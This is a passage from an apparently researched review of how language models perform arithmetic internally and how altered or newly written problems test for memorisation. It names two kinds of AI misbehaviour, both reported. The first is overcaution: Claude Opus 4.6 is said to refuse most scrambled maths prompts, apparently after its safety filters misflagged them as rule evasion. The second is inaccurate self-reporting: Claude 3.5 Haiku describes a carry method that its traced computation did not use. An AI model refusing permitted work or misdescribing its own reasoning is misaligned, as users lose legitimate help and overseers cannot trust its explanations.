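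Rules like these can jointly determine an answer that none of them could alone. Suppose one neuron boosts answers from 150 to 180, another boosts answers ending in 8, and a third boosts answers that leave a remainder of 2 when divided by 3. Only 158 satisfies all three. Without the range neuron, 128 and 188 would fit equally well.

Ablation supports this account. Switching off all the neurons for one heuristic lowered accuracy on the problems it covered from 95% to an average of 66%, and had less effect on other problems. Accuracy fell much further when the researchers switched off neurons from several heuristics that applied to the same problem. In Pythia-6.9B, switching off 25 such neurons per layer brought accuracy close to zero at every stage of training tested. The heuristics developed gradually, with no sign that they replaced an earlier method.

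It is less clear why the model gets particular problems wrong. The problems it got wrong had more matching neurons on average than those it got right, so the errors don't seem to come from too few heuristics covering them. The neurons gave the correct answer slightly less total support when the model was wrong, sometimes because a neuron failed to respond to a problem that its rule covered. This difference came from only 50 right and 50 wrong answers.

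The classification is also approximate. A neuron qualified for a rule if the problems that activated it overlapped by more than 60% with the problems the rule predicted. The researchers chose the rules by looking at activation patterns, and they acknowledge that human expectations may have shaped the categories. A procedure nobody had thought of could therefore look like a collection of separate rules.

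The same network can learn both to calculate answers and to recall memorized ones. In *Neuron-Level Differentiation of Memorization and Generalization in Large Language Models*, Huang, Fu and colleagues (2024) trained models to do both and could often switch a model from one to the other by changing selected neurons.

### Addition by rotation

Kantamneni and Tegmark (2025), in *Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition*, argue that models do have an algorithm. They studied GPT-J, Pythia-6.9B and Llama 3.1 8B on all 10,000 sums of two numbers from 0 to 99. They found that much of a model's hidden state for a number $a$ follows a pattern built from nine values:

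$$a,\quad \cos\frac{2\pi a}{T},\quad \sin\frac{2\pi a}{T}\qquad \text{for } T = 2, 5, 10 \text{ and } 100.$$

The first value grows steadily with the number. Each cosine and sine pair gives a position on a circle, and the positions repeat every $T$ numbers. On the circle with $T = 10$, all numbers that end in 6 share a position. A line combined with a circle makes a helix, so Kantamneni and Tegmark call the pattern a generalised helix.

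To add two numbers on a circle, you add their angles. For 36 + 59, two of the circles work like this:

- With $T = 10$, 36 is at 216° and 59 is at 324°. The total is 540°, or 180° after removing a full turn, which is the position of numbers that end in 5.
- With $T = 100$, 36 is at 129.6° and 59 is at 212.4°. The total is 342°, which is the position of 95.

The larger circle identifies the answer, but neighbouring numbers on it are only 3.6° apart, so a small error would change the result. Neighbours are 36° apart on the circle with $T = 10$. Kantamneni and Tegmark call this method the Clock algorithm, following earlier research on small networks.

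Patching experiments tested whether GPT-J uses the helix. Putting the real hidden state for the first number of a sum into a run with a different first number raised the correct answer's score by up to 8.34. Putting in the fitted helix instead raised it by up to 7.21, compared with 3.09 for a polynomial with the same number of terms. A helix fitted to the numbers in a random order had no causal effect. But for multiplication by 1.5, the helix raised the score by 5.16 and the real state by 7.86, so GPT-J seems to use other information too for that task.

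In GPT-J, the MLPs in layers 14 to 18 build the helix for the answer, and later layers convert it into a token. Formulas based on the helix reproduced about 75% of the performance of the most important neurons. But Kantamneni and Tegmark could not isolate the step that turns the helices for 36 and 59 into the helix for 95. They suspect that the model uses the identity

$$\cos(x+y) = \cos x\cos y - \sin x\sin y,$$

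and they accept that the Clock may be one method among several. The evidence for it was weaker in Llama 3.1 8B than in the other two models.

The pattern may not extend to newer models either. *Beyond the Readout* (Juan, Ferrando de las Morenas and colleagues, 2026) looked for the parts of the hidden state that control the answer in Google's Gemma 4 12B. The parts that best fitted these circular patterns accounted for only 23% of the total effect, compared with 84% in Llama 3.1 8B. Gemma writes each digit as a separate token, which may be one reason for the difference.

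### How Claude 3.5 Haiku adds 36 and 59

In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) at Anthropic traced how Claude 3.5 Haiku, a commercial model released in 2024, computes the same sum. They trained a second network to imitate the model's MLPs using easier-to-interpret units called features. They then mapped how the features influenced one another and tested parts of the map by changing values in the original model.

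The map for 36 + 59 has two parallel paths. In one, features for a number near 36 and a number near 60 lead to a feature for a sum near 92. In the other, a feature for "ends in 6 plus ends in 9" leads to one for "ends in 5". Together, the two paths give 95, the closest number to 92 that ends in 5.

The model has therefore learned the addition table for single digits, as schoolchildren do. Unlike them, it doesn't appear to carry the 1 from 6 + 9 into the tens column, because the estimate already includes it. If the model used only these two paths, the estimate would need to be within 5 of the correct answer. A larger error would usually make the answer wrong by a multiple of ten.

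The feature for 6 + 9 was also active in texts that don't look like arithmetic. In a table of astronomical observations, it became active where the model predicted the end time of a measurement that started at minute 6. Earlier measurements had lasted 38 or 39 minutes, and the model predicted minute 45. The feature also became active in a citation to volume 36 of the journal *Polymer*. The first volume appeared in 1960, so the year of volume 36 is 1959 + 36, or 1995. When the researchers replaced this feature with the one for 9 + 9, the predicted year changed to 1998.

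Features can also serve as steps in a longer calculation. Given (4 + 5) * 3, the model correctly answered 27. The features for 4 + 5 made 9 a more likely answer, but they also supplied the 9 for the multiplication. Other features represented the type of expression and helped the model treat 9 as an intermediate result.

When asked how it had added 36 and 59, Claude said it had added 6 and 9, carried the 1 and then added the tens. That method is correct, but when the researchers traced Claude's answer in this longer conversation, they found the same two paths as before. They explain that the model learns to calculate and to describe calculations separately, and that its descriptions imitate explanations in the training data. A model's explanation is therefore poor evidence of which procedure it used.

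Lindsey and colleagues say their method gave satisfying insight for only about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and that even their successful examples capture only a small part of what happens in the model.

### How the accounts fit together

The three accounts divide the information about an answer in similar ways.

| Account | Last digit | Approximate size | Main gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nikankin and colleagues | Neurons for remainders and digit patterns | Neurons for ranges | Why particular problems fail |
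| Kantamneni and Tegmark | Circles with periods 2, 5 and 10 | A line and a circle with period 100 | How the model adds the angles |
| Lindsey and colleagues | Features for pairs of last digits | Features for approximate numbers and sums | How common the two paths are |

The two accounts also describe different levels of the same network. A neuron that responds whenever the answer ends in 5 follows a heuristic, but it may do so by responding to one position on the circle with period 10. Kantamneni and Tegmark found that the activity of important neurons in GPT-J rose and fell with the periods of the helix. Nikankin and colleagues accept that models use such patterns but consider them only part of a broader mechanism.

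The conflict is about the step that combines the two numbers. The Clock applies one rule to every pair, while a lookup table or a bag of heuristics contains many rules that each cover some pairs. A faulty table entry for 6 + 9 would make a model worse at sums with those last digits, but a fault in a general rotation should affect sums of all kinds. Nobody has isolated the rotation, so the evidence doesn't settle which description is right. *Disentangling Mathematical Reasoning in LLMs* (2026) likewise treats a unified account of arithmetic in language models as an open problem.

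### Do models calculate intermediate results?

Solving an expression with two operations requires working out which comes first. In *Interpreting the Latent Structure of Operator Precedence in Language Models*, Yugeswardeenoo, Nukala and colleagues (2025) tested Llama 3.2 3B on 8,547 expressions such as 2 + 3 × 3, some with parentheses, and analysed the 4,401 it answered correctly. They used the logit lens, which applies the model's final output step to the hidden states of earlier layers, to find which token each state favoured. In 63.6% of cases, the intermediate result (9 in this example) was the top token at some point from layer 16 onward. It always became the top token just after an MLP.

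A probe also predicted with 100% accuracy, from an operator's hidden state, whether that operation should be done first or second. The hidden state therefore contains this information, but the task was easy because the operators and any parentheses determine the order in such short expressions.

To test whether the model uses this information, the researchers swapped some values between the hidden states of the two operators. In several cases, this changed the model's top answer. For 2 + 3 × 3, the model then ranked 15, the result of adding first, above the correct answer, 11. However, the researchers chose the values that most promoted the wrong answer, and they gave examples but no success rate. They also excluded the expressions that the model got wrong, nearly half of them, so the results can't show whether those errors came from the order of operations or from the arithmetic.

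### The same neurons in sums, stories and code

If a model has a general procedure for arithmetic, it should use it however the problem is worded. In July 2026, Naganna, Sijan and Kalita (2026), in *Are Arithmetic Heuristic Neurons Form-Invariant?*, tested this with three Llama models. They presented the same calculations as bare symbols, Python code and short word problems. Accuracy on multiplication depended heavily on the format:

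| Model | Symbols | Code | Word problems |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 1B | 21.0% | 73.3% | 48.2% |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 65.0% | 90.3% | 49.0% |
| Llama 3 8B | 75.4% | 96.9% | 65.3% |

These differences could mean that the model has a separate mechanism for each format, or that it has one mechanism that doesn't always work. Naganna and colleagues listed the most important neurons for each of the three formats, then kept those that appeared on every list. The overlap was greatest when each list had about 50 to 100 neurons per layer.

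They then switched off all neurons in the second half of Llama 3 8B except those shared by the lists. For addition and subtraction, the shared neurons preserved nearly all of the correct answer's normalised score once each list included about 100 to 500 neurons per layer. Multiplication and division needed more. Switching off only the shared neurons quickly lowered the score, while switching off the same number of random neurons had little effect.

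The shared neurons also followed similar heuristics in each format, though often not identical ones. On average, 31% had exactly the same labels in all three formats. A looser measure, the number of labels two formats had in common divided by the number found in either, averaged 0.75. Some of this overlap is due to chance, since randomly shuffling the labels for multiplication still gave 0.57, compared with 0.76 before shuffling.

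The main test used calculations that the model got right in code or a word problem but wrong in symbols. The researchers copied the shared neurons' values at the last token from the successful run into the failed one. Copying about 50 neurons per layer corrected more than 97% of the failed additions and subtractions. It corrected 80 to 85% of multiplications and about 90% of divisions when the successful run was a word problem. Copying from code gave less consistent results for division. Copying random neurons corrected almost nothing.

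Naganna and colleagues conclude that failures in one format mostly come from the state of a shared circuit, not from the use of a different circuit.

### Did the patch restart a calculation or supply the answer?

The high repair rate doesn't establish that conclusion, because the successful run may already contain the answer at the point where the researchers copy from it. In Llama 3 8B, they patched neurons from layer 16 onward. A probe could predict the answer more than half the time from layer 19, and its accuracy reached 92 to 97% by layer 29. So in most of the patched layers, the answer is already available or nearly so.

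The neurons' labels support the same conclusion. For addition, between 75% and 81% of the labels, depending on the format, describe the result rather than the numbers being added. Suppose the model gets 36 + 59 right in code but answers 85 in symbols. Copying neurons that favour answers above 90 and answers that end in 5 could correct the mistake without restarting any calculation, even if the model had reached 95 in a different way in code.

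Naganna and colleagues describe a control that could help. Instead of copying values from the same calculation, they copy them from one with different numbers, such as 21 + 17. Its possible results would mean different things:

- If the model then answered 95, the patch would have revived the calculation in the failed run, since the other run had no reason to contain 95.
- If it answered 38, the patch would have brought in information about the other sum. That could be the answer 38, or the numbers 21 and 17, from which later layers could still calculate it.
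- If it gave some other wrong answer, the patch would depend on matching numbers, but it still wouldn't be clear whether it carried the numbers or their sum.

The paper's written results compare the matched patches only with random neurons. This shows that the selected neurons matter for arithmetic, but not what information they carry. Even if patches from runs with mismatched numbers never repaired an answer, that would fit both explanations. A better test would copy activations from a run with different numbers but the same answer, such as 41 + 54. If this repaired 36 + 59 as often as the matched patches do, the patch would probably be supplying the result.

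Juan and colleagues gave Gemma 4 12B additions and subtractions as text and as images. For each combination of operation and format, they found 22 directions in the space of hidden states where swapping values between two problems usually swapped their answers. Within the same format, directions found for one operation had 77.3% as much effect on the other operation's problems as the directions found for those problems. The model therefore represents 52 in a similar way whether it comes from 17 + 35 or from 91 − 39. But addition and subtraction are different calculations, so the model can represent their answers similarly without using the same procedure to reach them.

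The overlap between text and images was smaller. For the same operation, directions from one format had 53.2% as much effect on the other format as that format's own directions. This rose to 91.4% after the researchers rotated and rescaled the values to match. The two formats therefore arrange numbers in much the same pattern, but along different directions.

They also checked whether the similarity came only from preparing to write the same digit. Because Gemma writes 52 as two tokens, they could separate the nine directions that determine the next digit from 13 that have little direct effect on it. In those 13 directions, they swapped in another number with the same first digit, such as 57 for 52. The model still wrote the 5, but the digit after it came from the new number in 77.6% of cases. The model had evidently represented the whole number before writing any of it. Llama's single-token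 answers don't allow this test. But they ran the experiment at layer 43 of 48, so they were again testing a nearly finished result rather than the calculation that produced it.

Mehrafarin and Konstas (2026), in *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers*, took hidden states from late layers of Llama 3.1 8B as it wrote out its reasoning. They put each state into a run where the model had to answer immediately, and recorded whether the answer was right. From these results, they built a direction for each question, pointing towards the helpful states and away from the unhelpful ones. Across 25 tasks, applying these directions raised accuracy on direct answers from 46% to 85%, but accuracy stayed at 46% when they averaged the directions over all questions in a task.

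A general instruction to start the right procedure should have helped with more than one question, so this suggests that the directions mostly carry information specific to each question. That information isn't always the final answer, since the model often wrote a few short steps before answering on arithmetic tasks. The 85% doesn't measure what the model could do with a new question, because the researchers used the correct answers to decide which states were helpful.

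The best evidence that different contexts share part of a calculation comes from Claude 3.5 Haiku. Replacing the model's 6 + 9 feature changed the year in the *Polymer* citation. Suppressing that feature affected the output mostly through later features for the sum, so the intervention acted on a step before the final answer. The researchers showed this in only one citation.

The experiments show that the Llama models use the same last stage of arithmetic for symbols, word problems and code, but the earlier stages may differ. Naganna and colleagues cite Mamidanna and colleagues (2025), who found that the attention components that bring numbers to the last token in simple prompts were not enough for word problems or code. A model could fail to bring the numbers to the last token and still give the right answer after a patch from a successful run.

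### Reuse, reliability and unfamiliar methods

These experiments cover a narrow part of what language models do. Most use open models with fewer than 15 billion parameters, use numbers below 1,000, and require the model to answer without written steps. Many also require the answer to be a single token, so the model never has to write one digit before working out the next. The experiments usually trace only problems that the model got right. The leading models of 2026 often write long solutions, and these experiments provide little evidence about how those models choose or check each step.

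A mechanism can be widely reused and still be unreliable. Llama 3 8B uses many of the same neurons for multiplication in every format, yet it gets 97% right in code and 65% in word problems. GPT-J represents numbers on a helix but gets almost one in five two-digit sums wrong. An error in a shared component could also affect every format that depends on it.

An unfamiliar method can still be general. Combining an estimate with the last digit works for every sum of two-digit numbers if the estimate is always within 5. Llama 3.1 8B, whose helix contains both kinds of information, gets 98% of these sums right. The small network that learned the digits of a sum in the opposite order to people also did well on problems with the largest possible carries. By contrast, the circuit that seems to retrieve answers to leaked test questions wouldn't help with a new question. Estimating and matching the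 last digit would become a shortcut on six-digit sums if the estimate were accurate only to the nearest thousand, because the method wouldn't determine the tens and hundreds digits.

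## What do altered and newly written problems reveal?

A model may do worse on altered problems because it memorised the originals, but harder arithmetic, confusing wording or a refusal to answer can also lower its score. The best-known study of altered problems drew a strong conclusion about reasoning that its data only partly support. In a 2026 test, two of the three leading models did well even on scrambled text, while open models did much worse.

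### Two ways to check for memorised answers

Researchers can write new problems of the same kind as those in a test, or make controlled changes to the test's own problems. New problems show whether a model's score holds up on items that can't have been in its training data, but a lower score may only mean that they are harder than the originals. Controlled changes allow a closer comparison, because each altered problem has an original. Researchers can also change only the names or only the numbers to see which change affects the score. But an altered problem still resembles its original, so a model that memorised the original solution may be able to reuse most of it.

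Zhang, Da and colleagues (2024) took the first approach in *A Careful Examination of Large Language Model Performance on Grade School Arithmetic*. They had people write about 1,200 new problems, called GSM1k, to match GSM8K in difficulty. Some models scored up to 8 points lower on the new problems, and models that were more likely to reproduce GSM8K's text tended to have larger gaps. The leading models of the time had little or no gap, and all the models could solve some of the new problems. Memorisation had probably inflated some scores, but it couldn't account for most of the models' performance on GSM8K. Wu and colleagues also tested Qwen on new arithmetic problems, which they generated with RandomCalculation.

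### The same problem with different numbers

Mirzadeh, Alizadeh and colleagues (2024) took the second approach in *GSM-Symbolic*. They turned 100 GSM8K problems into templates with slots for names and numbers, then filled each template in 50 ways to get 5,000 variants.

One template is about how long a cook needs to peel and sauté some food. Suppose she peels 6 shrimp a minute, sautés 30 in 10 minutes and has 90 to prepare. The answer is 90/6 + (90/30) × 10 = 45 minutes. In another version, she peels 8 onions a minute, sautés 40 in 12 minutes and has 160 to prepare. The answer is 160/8 + (160/40) × 12 = 68 minutes. The method is the same, so a model that has learned it should be able to solve both.

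Mirzadeh and colleagues tested 25 models and reported that accuracy generally fell on the variants. For example, Microsoft's phi-2 fell from 53% to 41.4%, and Google's Gemma 2 27B from 92% to 88.3%.

Another experiment added a clause that seemed relevant but didn't affect the answer. In one problem, Oliver picks 44 kiwis on Friday, 58 on Saturday and twice Friday's number on Sunday, but five of Sunday's kiwis are smaller than average. The answer is 44 + 58 + 88 = 190, but some models subtracted the five small ones. Golsefid (2026) notes in *Measuring Stability and Failure Behavior in Language Models Under Structured Perturbations* that such a clause lowered accuracy by up to 65%.

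Mirzadeh and colleagues concluded that the models imitated reasoning steps from their training data rather than reasoning logically. If so, high GSM8K scores would be weak evidence of transfer, even to problems in which only the numbers have changed.

### Could the drops be due to chance?

In *The Importance of Being Statistically Earnest*, Długosz, Oliveira and Díaz-Rodríguez (2026) retested 20 of the 25 models to check whether the drops were larger than chance alone would produce. All 20 had open weights and 2 to 27 billion parameters.

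A score based on 100 questions is imprecise. A model with a 50% chance of getting each question right could easily score anywhere from 40% to 60%. The 5,000 variants don't remove this imprecision, because the comparison still depends on 100 originals. The 50 variants of a template also aren't independent evidence, because a model that can't solve the cooking problem will probably fail most of its variants.

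Długosz and colleagues therefore used a mixed-effects model, a statistical method that gives each template its own baseline difficulty. It describes the probability $p$ of a right answer by

$$\ln\frac{p}{1-p} = \alpha + u_i + \beta v.$$

Here, $\alpha$ is the language model's general level, $u_i$ makes template $i$ easier or harder than average, and $v$ is 0 for an original and 1 for a variant. The quantity to estimate is $\beta$, the difference between variants and originals after allowing for each template's difficulty. The $u_i$ are called random effects because the method treats the 100 templates as a sample from a larger population, so researchers can also draw conclusions about similar problems.

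The odds ratio, $e^{\beta}$, is easier to interpret. For Llama 3 8B, it was 0.49, so the odds of a right answer were about half as high on the variants. If the model gets a question right 80% of the time, the odds are 4 to 1. Multiplying them by 0.49 gives about 2 to 1, or a 66% chance of getting the variant right.

To see how much the estimate depended on the choice of templates, the researchers drew 100 templates at random from the original 100, allowing repeats, and estimated $\beta$ again. They did this 2,000 times for each model. For Llama 3 8B, about 26 of the 2,000 estimates showed no drop. Doubling that share, to allow for changes in either direction, gives a p-value of 0.026, which is below the conventional 0.05 threshold for statistical significance.

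Only eight of the 20 models had significant drops. That count may be too high, because 20 tests at this threshold would produce one false alarm on average even if no model's performance had really dropped. After correcting for the number of tests, only phi-2's drop was still significant.

These results weaken the evidence about individual models, but they don't show that the other drops were due to chance. Accuracy fell in 19 of the 20 models, and the average loss across all 20 was 5.3 points. Llama 3 8B Instruct lost 7.1 points, almost as much as Llama 3 8B, and its drop narrowly missed statistical significance. But the 19 drops aren't independent, because every model answered the same 100 original problems, which may happen to be slightly easier than typical versions of their templates. Długosz and colleagues tested each model separately, so their tests don't show whether there was a general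 drop across models.

### The variants contained larger numbers

Długosz and colleagues also found that the variants tend to contain larger whole numbers than the original problems, a difference that Mirzadeh and colleagues had dismissed as insignificant. At the cutoff where the two sets differ most, the share of numbers at or below the cutoff is 12 percentage points lower in the variants. A model that always uses the right method could therefore still do worse on the variants because the arithmetic is harder.

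To allow for this, the researchers gave each question a number load, the sum of the base-10 logarithms of its whole numbers:

$$\gamma = \sum_{n} \log_{10} n.$$

Making a number ten times larger adds 1 to the load. The shrimp problem has a load of 5.2, and the onion version has 5.8. The researchers then added $\gamma$ to the mixed-effects model to compare originals and variants with similar loads. The table shows the results for the eight models with significant drops.

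| Model | Originals | Variants | Odds ratio | Odds ratio after allowing for number size | Still significant? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| phi-2 | 60.0% | 39.7% | 0.23 | 0.31 | Yes |
| Phi-3.5-mini-instruct | 87.0% | 79.4% | 0.33 | 0.59 | No |
| Gemma 2B | 19.0% | 12.0% | 0.42 | 0.49 | No |
| Gemma 2 9B | 69.0% | 61.1% | 0.43 | 0.40 | Yes |
| Mathstral 7B | 82.0% | 75.1% | 0.47 | 0.49 | Yes |
| Llama 3 8B | 55.0% | 47.4% | 0.49 | 0.45 | Yes |
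| Gemma 7B Instruct | 31.0% | 22.8% | 0.50 | 0.58 | No |
| Mistral 7B Instruct v0.1 | 36.0% | 27.5% | 0.50 | 0.66 | No |

After controlling for number size, half the drops were no longer significant, but number size doesn't fully explain them. It seems to account for much of the drop in Phi-3.5-mini, whose odds ratio rose from 0.33 to 0.59. Gemma 2B's odds ratio barely changed, and its result lost significance mainly because the estimate was imprecise from the start. Number size explained none of the drop in Gemma 2 9B and Llama 3 8B. The measure of number size is also crude, because it ignores fractions, decimals and the kind of calculation required.

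### Letting a program do the sums

The original test shows a model eight worked examples before each question. Długosz and colleagues rewrote these examples in four ways to see what caused the drops. One version changed the wording, and another used a fixed layout that listed the given quantities and the target before the solution. In the other two, the model wrote a short Python program and an interpreter did the calculation. For five of the eight models, the drop was not significant in any of the four formats.

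The phi-2 results are the most informative. With the original examples, it scored 20 points lower on the variants than on the originals. When it wrote simple programs, it got 63.0% of the originals and 66.6% of the variants right. So it could work out which calculations the variants required but often failed to carry them out correctly. The researchers attribute this to weak arithmetic. Memorisation could also contribute, since remembering numbers from an original solution helps a model only when it writes the numbers itself rather than having a program calculate them.

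The other explanations are weaker. Długosz and colleagues suggest that the fixed layout helped Gemma 2B keep track of what each number referred to, because with that layout its accuracy no longer dropped from the originals to the variants. But the gap closed mostly because its accuracy on the originals fell from 19% to 12%, while its accuracy on the variants rose only from 12.0% to 14.5%. For Llama 3 8B, the reworded examples lowered accuracy on the originals from 55% to 21%, and the model often returned an empty answer. The researchers suggest that Gemma 2 9B and Mathstral relied on learned patterns, but only because they found no other explanation.

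### Adding irrelevant sentences

Długosz and colleagues did not retest the variants with an irrelevant clause, so their criticism doesn't cover the largest drops in *GSM-Symbolic*. They also left out the original study's OpenAI models and didn't add any newer ones.

In a newer study, Golsefid added irrelevant sentences to the same 100 original problems and tested four models. Her main score, accuracy weighted by how much of the text changed, fell from 89.3% to 68.3% for OpenAI's GPT-4o mini but stayed within 1.5 points of the baseline for o4-mini, Gemini 2.5 Flash and phi4-mini. So not every model is sensitive to irrelevant text, and phi4-mini was not, even though it is a small model that got only 72% of the original problems right.

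This experiment differs from the earlier one. Golsefid used a language model to check that each added sentence was irrelevant, while the clauses added in *GSM-Symbolic* resemble conditions of the problem. People usually mention a detail because it matters, so a reader could reasonably wonder whether Oliver's small kiwis should count. A model that subtracts them has misread the question, but it may still be able to add and multiply correctly.

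### Mathematics problems in scrambled text

A more drastic test is to scramble a problem's text and tell the model how to restore it. Golikov, Opryshko and colleagues (2026), in *Robust Reasoning Benchmark*, applied 13 such changes to the AIME papers from 2024 and 2025. Every change is reversible, so the numbers, the logic and the answer stay the same. The changes fall into four groups:

- Substitutions add double negatives ("not not prime"), replace words with their opposites or wrap them in meaningless symbols. The prompt defines the opposites and symbols.
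- Mixed problems alternate the lines, words or individual characters of two problems, and the model has to solve only the first.
- Reversals put the sentences or words in reverse order, or spell each word backwards.
- Grids arrange the text in a pattern such as a zigzag or the edge of a rectangle.

In the horizontal "snake" grid, for example, every second row runs backwards. "What is 34 times 27?" could appear as "What is 34" on the first row and "?72 semit" on the second. A person with pen and paper can restore the text, but a model receives it as unfamiliar tokens.

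Averaged over the 13 changes, accuracy fell by 3% for GPT-5.4 and 8% for Gemini 3.1 Pro. The average drop for open models was as high as 54%, and a 30-billion-parameter Qwen3 model lost 47%. Changes that broke words into separate characters lowered accuracy much more than the substitutions did. On AIME 2024, Gemini scored 99% with the horizontal snake but only 65% when the text ran up and down the columns. Qwen3 scored 16% and about 1% on the horizontal and vertical versions, respectively.

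These drops partly measure how well a model can restore the text, which it must do before it can solve the problem. If it gets one exponent wrong, it may correctly solve a different problem. Responses also counted as failures if they reached a limit of 32,000 tokens. On the rectangle problems, the seven-billion-parameter Nemotron model wrote about 27,000 tokens on average and got none right, so some of its attempts may have reached the limit. Golikov and colleagues see the results as evidence that open models' reasoning depends on standard text. The results also fit a simpler explanation, that these models can't reliably rearrange characters.

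Claude Opus 4.6 had an average drop of 52%, close to those of the weakest open models, but for a different reason. Golikov and colleagues found that it refused most prompts that involved rearranging symbols. They suspect that its safety filters wrongly flagged the scrambled text as an attempt to get around its rules. They didn't test this explanation, but the refusals alone show that the 52% drop doesn't measure Claude's mathematical ability.

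A model can also do worse on an unaltered problem when other problems come before it in the prompt. Golikov and colleagues gave models several unrelated AIME problems in one prompt and scored only the last. All five open models became less accurate as the number of earlier problems rose. In the middle and later layers, the models they examined still directed about 10 to 16.5% of their attention to the earlier problems while working on the last one. This misplaced attention may have caused the errors, but the measurements don't show that it did.

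### When a small change requires a new method

The variants in *GSM-Symbolic* keep the original method, so a model can solve them by repeating a familiar procedure. *MATH-Perturb* (Huang, Guo and colleagues, 2025) also tests whether a model stops using that procedure when it no longer works. It takes 279 of the hardest problems in MATH and makes two slightly edited versions of each. The original method still works on the simple version but fails on the hard one.

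Finding the smallest value of an expression shows how little text has to change:

| Version | Expression | Method | Smallest value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | $x^2-4x+11$ | Rewrite it as $(x-2)^2+7$ | 7 |
| Simple edit | $x^2-6x+11$ | Rewrite it as $(x-3)^2+2$ | 2 |
| Hard edit | $x^4-4x+11$ | Find where the slope $4x^3-4$ is zero | 8 |

OpenAI's o1-mini scored about 16 percentage points lower on the hard edits than on the original problems, and a reasoning version of Gemini 2.0 Flash scored about 13 points lower. Some models applied the original method without checking whether it still fitted. Changing only the numbers in a problem can't reveal this kind of memorisation, because the model has learned a real method but not when to use it.

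However, the hard edits often make a problem more difficult. The fourth-power expression usually requires calculus, so it would be harder even for someone who had never seen the original. The most convincing evidence that a model is wrongly relying on memory is therefore a response that uses the old method where it no longer applies. The same limitation affects *OMEGA*'s tests of whether models can switch to a different method.

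### Searching for the hardest variants

Random variants show how a model does on average but may miss the versions that cause the most trouble. Mondorf, Bell and colleagues (2026), in *LPDS*, search for those versions. (LPDS stands for logic-preserving difficulty scaling.) They start with 200 correct responses to different versions of a template and record the model's average hidden state for each. If a response to another version has an average hidden state $H$, its difficulty score is

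$$D = (H-\mu)^{T}\,\Sigma^{-1}\,(H-\mu),$$

where $\mu$ is the average for the correct responses and $\Sigma$ describes how they vary. If $H$ were a single number, $D$ would be the square of its distance from the average in standard deviations, so a response three standard deviations away would score 9. For Llama 3.1 8B on GSM-Symbolic templates, a wrong response had a higher score than a right one about 80% of the time.

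The search changes one name or number at a time, keeps the 16 versions with the highest scores, and repeats this for 15 rounds. After six rounds, Llama 3.1 8B typically got none of the remaining versions right. Mondorf and colleagues then compared all the versions they tried during the search with the same number of random ones. Qwen2.5-72B's accuracy was 2.2% lower on random versions than on the original GSM8K problems, and 9.0% lower on versions from the search. For Llama 3.2 3B, the drops were 9.7% and 17.6%. Llama 3.1 70B was the most robust, with a drop of 2.3% on versions from the search.

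Part of the larger drop comes from the search method, which scores each version by the model's own response and so favours versions the model has just got wrong. Each model also gets a different test, which makes comparisons between models less reliable. Every version keeps the same logic, but the search can choose numbers that make the arithmetic harder. The results show that a model with a good average can fail particular versions of a problem it usually solves, but they don't show how often a user would encounter those versions.

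The hard versions were also useful for training. Mondorf and colleagues used supervised fine-tuning to train Llama 3.1 8B on versions it had got wrong, then tested it on templates not in the training data. Its accuracy rose from 69.3% to 72.9% after training on the easiest third of these versions and to 83.0% after training on the hardest third, so training on some templates transferred to others. On the hardest problems that the model had originally failed, accuracy was 36.8% after training on the easiest third and 85.7% after training on the hardest third. All the test problems came from about 15 templates, so the exact figures are uncertain.

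### The same numbers in a different story

In *GSM-SEM*, Singh, Tu and colleagues (2026) changed each problem's story but kept its numbers. A problem about a spreading infection might become one about a rumour, with the same calculation and answer. They used language models to write the new stories and had two people check every problem in the final sets. They also rewrote problems from GSM-Symbolic and from GSM-Plus, an earlier collection that changes GSM8K problems, for example by adding distractions or altering the arithmetic.

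The table shows the average loss of accuracy relative to GSM8K. It covers 14 model settings, including GPT-5.1, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Llama 4 models.

| Test | Average drop in points |
|---|---|
| GSM8K, reworded | 1.2 |
| GSM8K, new story | 4.0 |
| GSM-Symbolic | 2.4 |
| GSM-Symbolic, new story | 8.3 |
| GSM-Plus | 5.4 |
| GSM-Plus, new story | 13.5 |

New stories lowered accuracy more than rewording did, and the drops were largest when the problems had already been changed in other ways. Singh and colleagues conclude that models are sensitive to changes in meaning even when the calculation stays the same. However, they filtered out some easy problems, which increases the drops, and the size of the drops depends heavily on how many they remove. Three other language models attempted each problem first, and if all three solved it, the researchers kept it only if its wording overlapped moderately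 with the original. At the strictest setting, they removed every problem that all three had solved, and the average relative drop on the combined tests rose to about 28%.

Some rewrites also make the problem harder to read. In one version, a shopper in effect has $1,100 and can spend all but $11 of it on snacks. In another, she spent $1,100 and got 1% of her money back as change. The second version requires a percentage calculation, and it is unclear whether the change is part of the $1,100. Rewriting can also help models. One original problem asks what someone earned in April without saying how many weeks to count, and models did better on a version that specified four.

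### What the wrong answers show

Accuracy alone can't distinguish these causes, but the responses sometimes can. Suppose a model has seen the shrimp problem, whose answer is 45, and now gets the onion version, whose answer is 68:

| Response | Most likely explanation |
|---|---|
| 45 minutes | It recalled the answer to the original |
| 20 + 4 × 12 = 58 minutes | It chose the right calculation but made an arithmetic error |
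| 20 + 12 = 32 minutes | It overlooked that each batch of 40 takes 12 minutes |
| A refusal or an empty response | Its mathematics remains untested |

While checking their problems, Singh and colleagues found that some faulty rewrites had accidentally changed the calculation, making the original answer wrong, but models sometimes gave that answer anyway. Repeating the original answer is much stronger evidence of memorisation than a drop in accuracy, because a model that worked from the new numbers would be unlikely to arrive at it. But it shows only that the model remembered those particular problems, and the same model may solve unfamiliar ones correctly.

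If accuracy doesn't fall, the sample may be too small to detect a change. In the retest by Długosz and colleagues, Gemma 7B scored 48.0% on the originals and 47.7% on the variants, but the 95% confidence interval for its odds ratio ran from 0.53 to 1.71. If the model gets an original question right half the time, that range corresponds to an accuracy of 35% to 63% on its variants. A steady score can also hide memorisation if the model has learned the template's solution and only needs to insert new numbers. A model can also do poorly on both sets, as Gemma 2 2B Instruct did, scoring about 42% on each.

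A model can also stay accurate on altered problems without checking whether a problem makes sense. Golsefid rewrote some of the 100 problems so that they rested on an impossible premise, and the right response was to point this out. The strongest model she tested, o4-mini, stayed close to its baseline when she reworded problems, added noise or changed the layout. But o4-mini, GPT-4o mini and Gemini 2.5 Flash each scored at most 8% on the impossible problems. They usually did the arithmetic and returned a number, a failure that tests with only solvable problems can't reveal. A language model graded the responses, so the exact percentages are uncertain.

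## How should an evaluation test for transfer?

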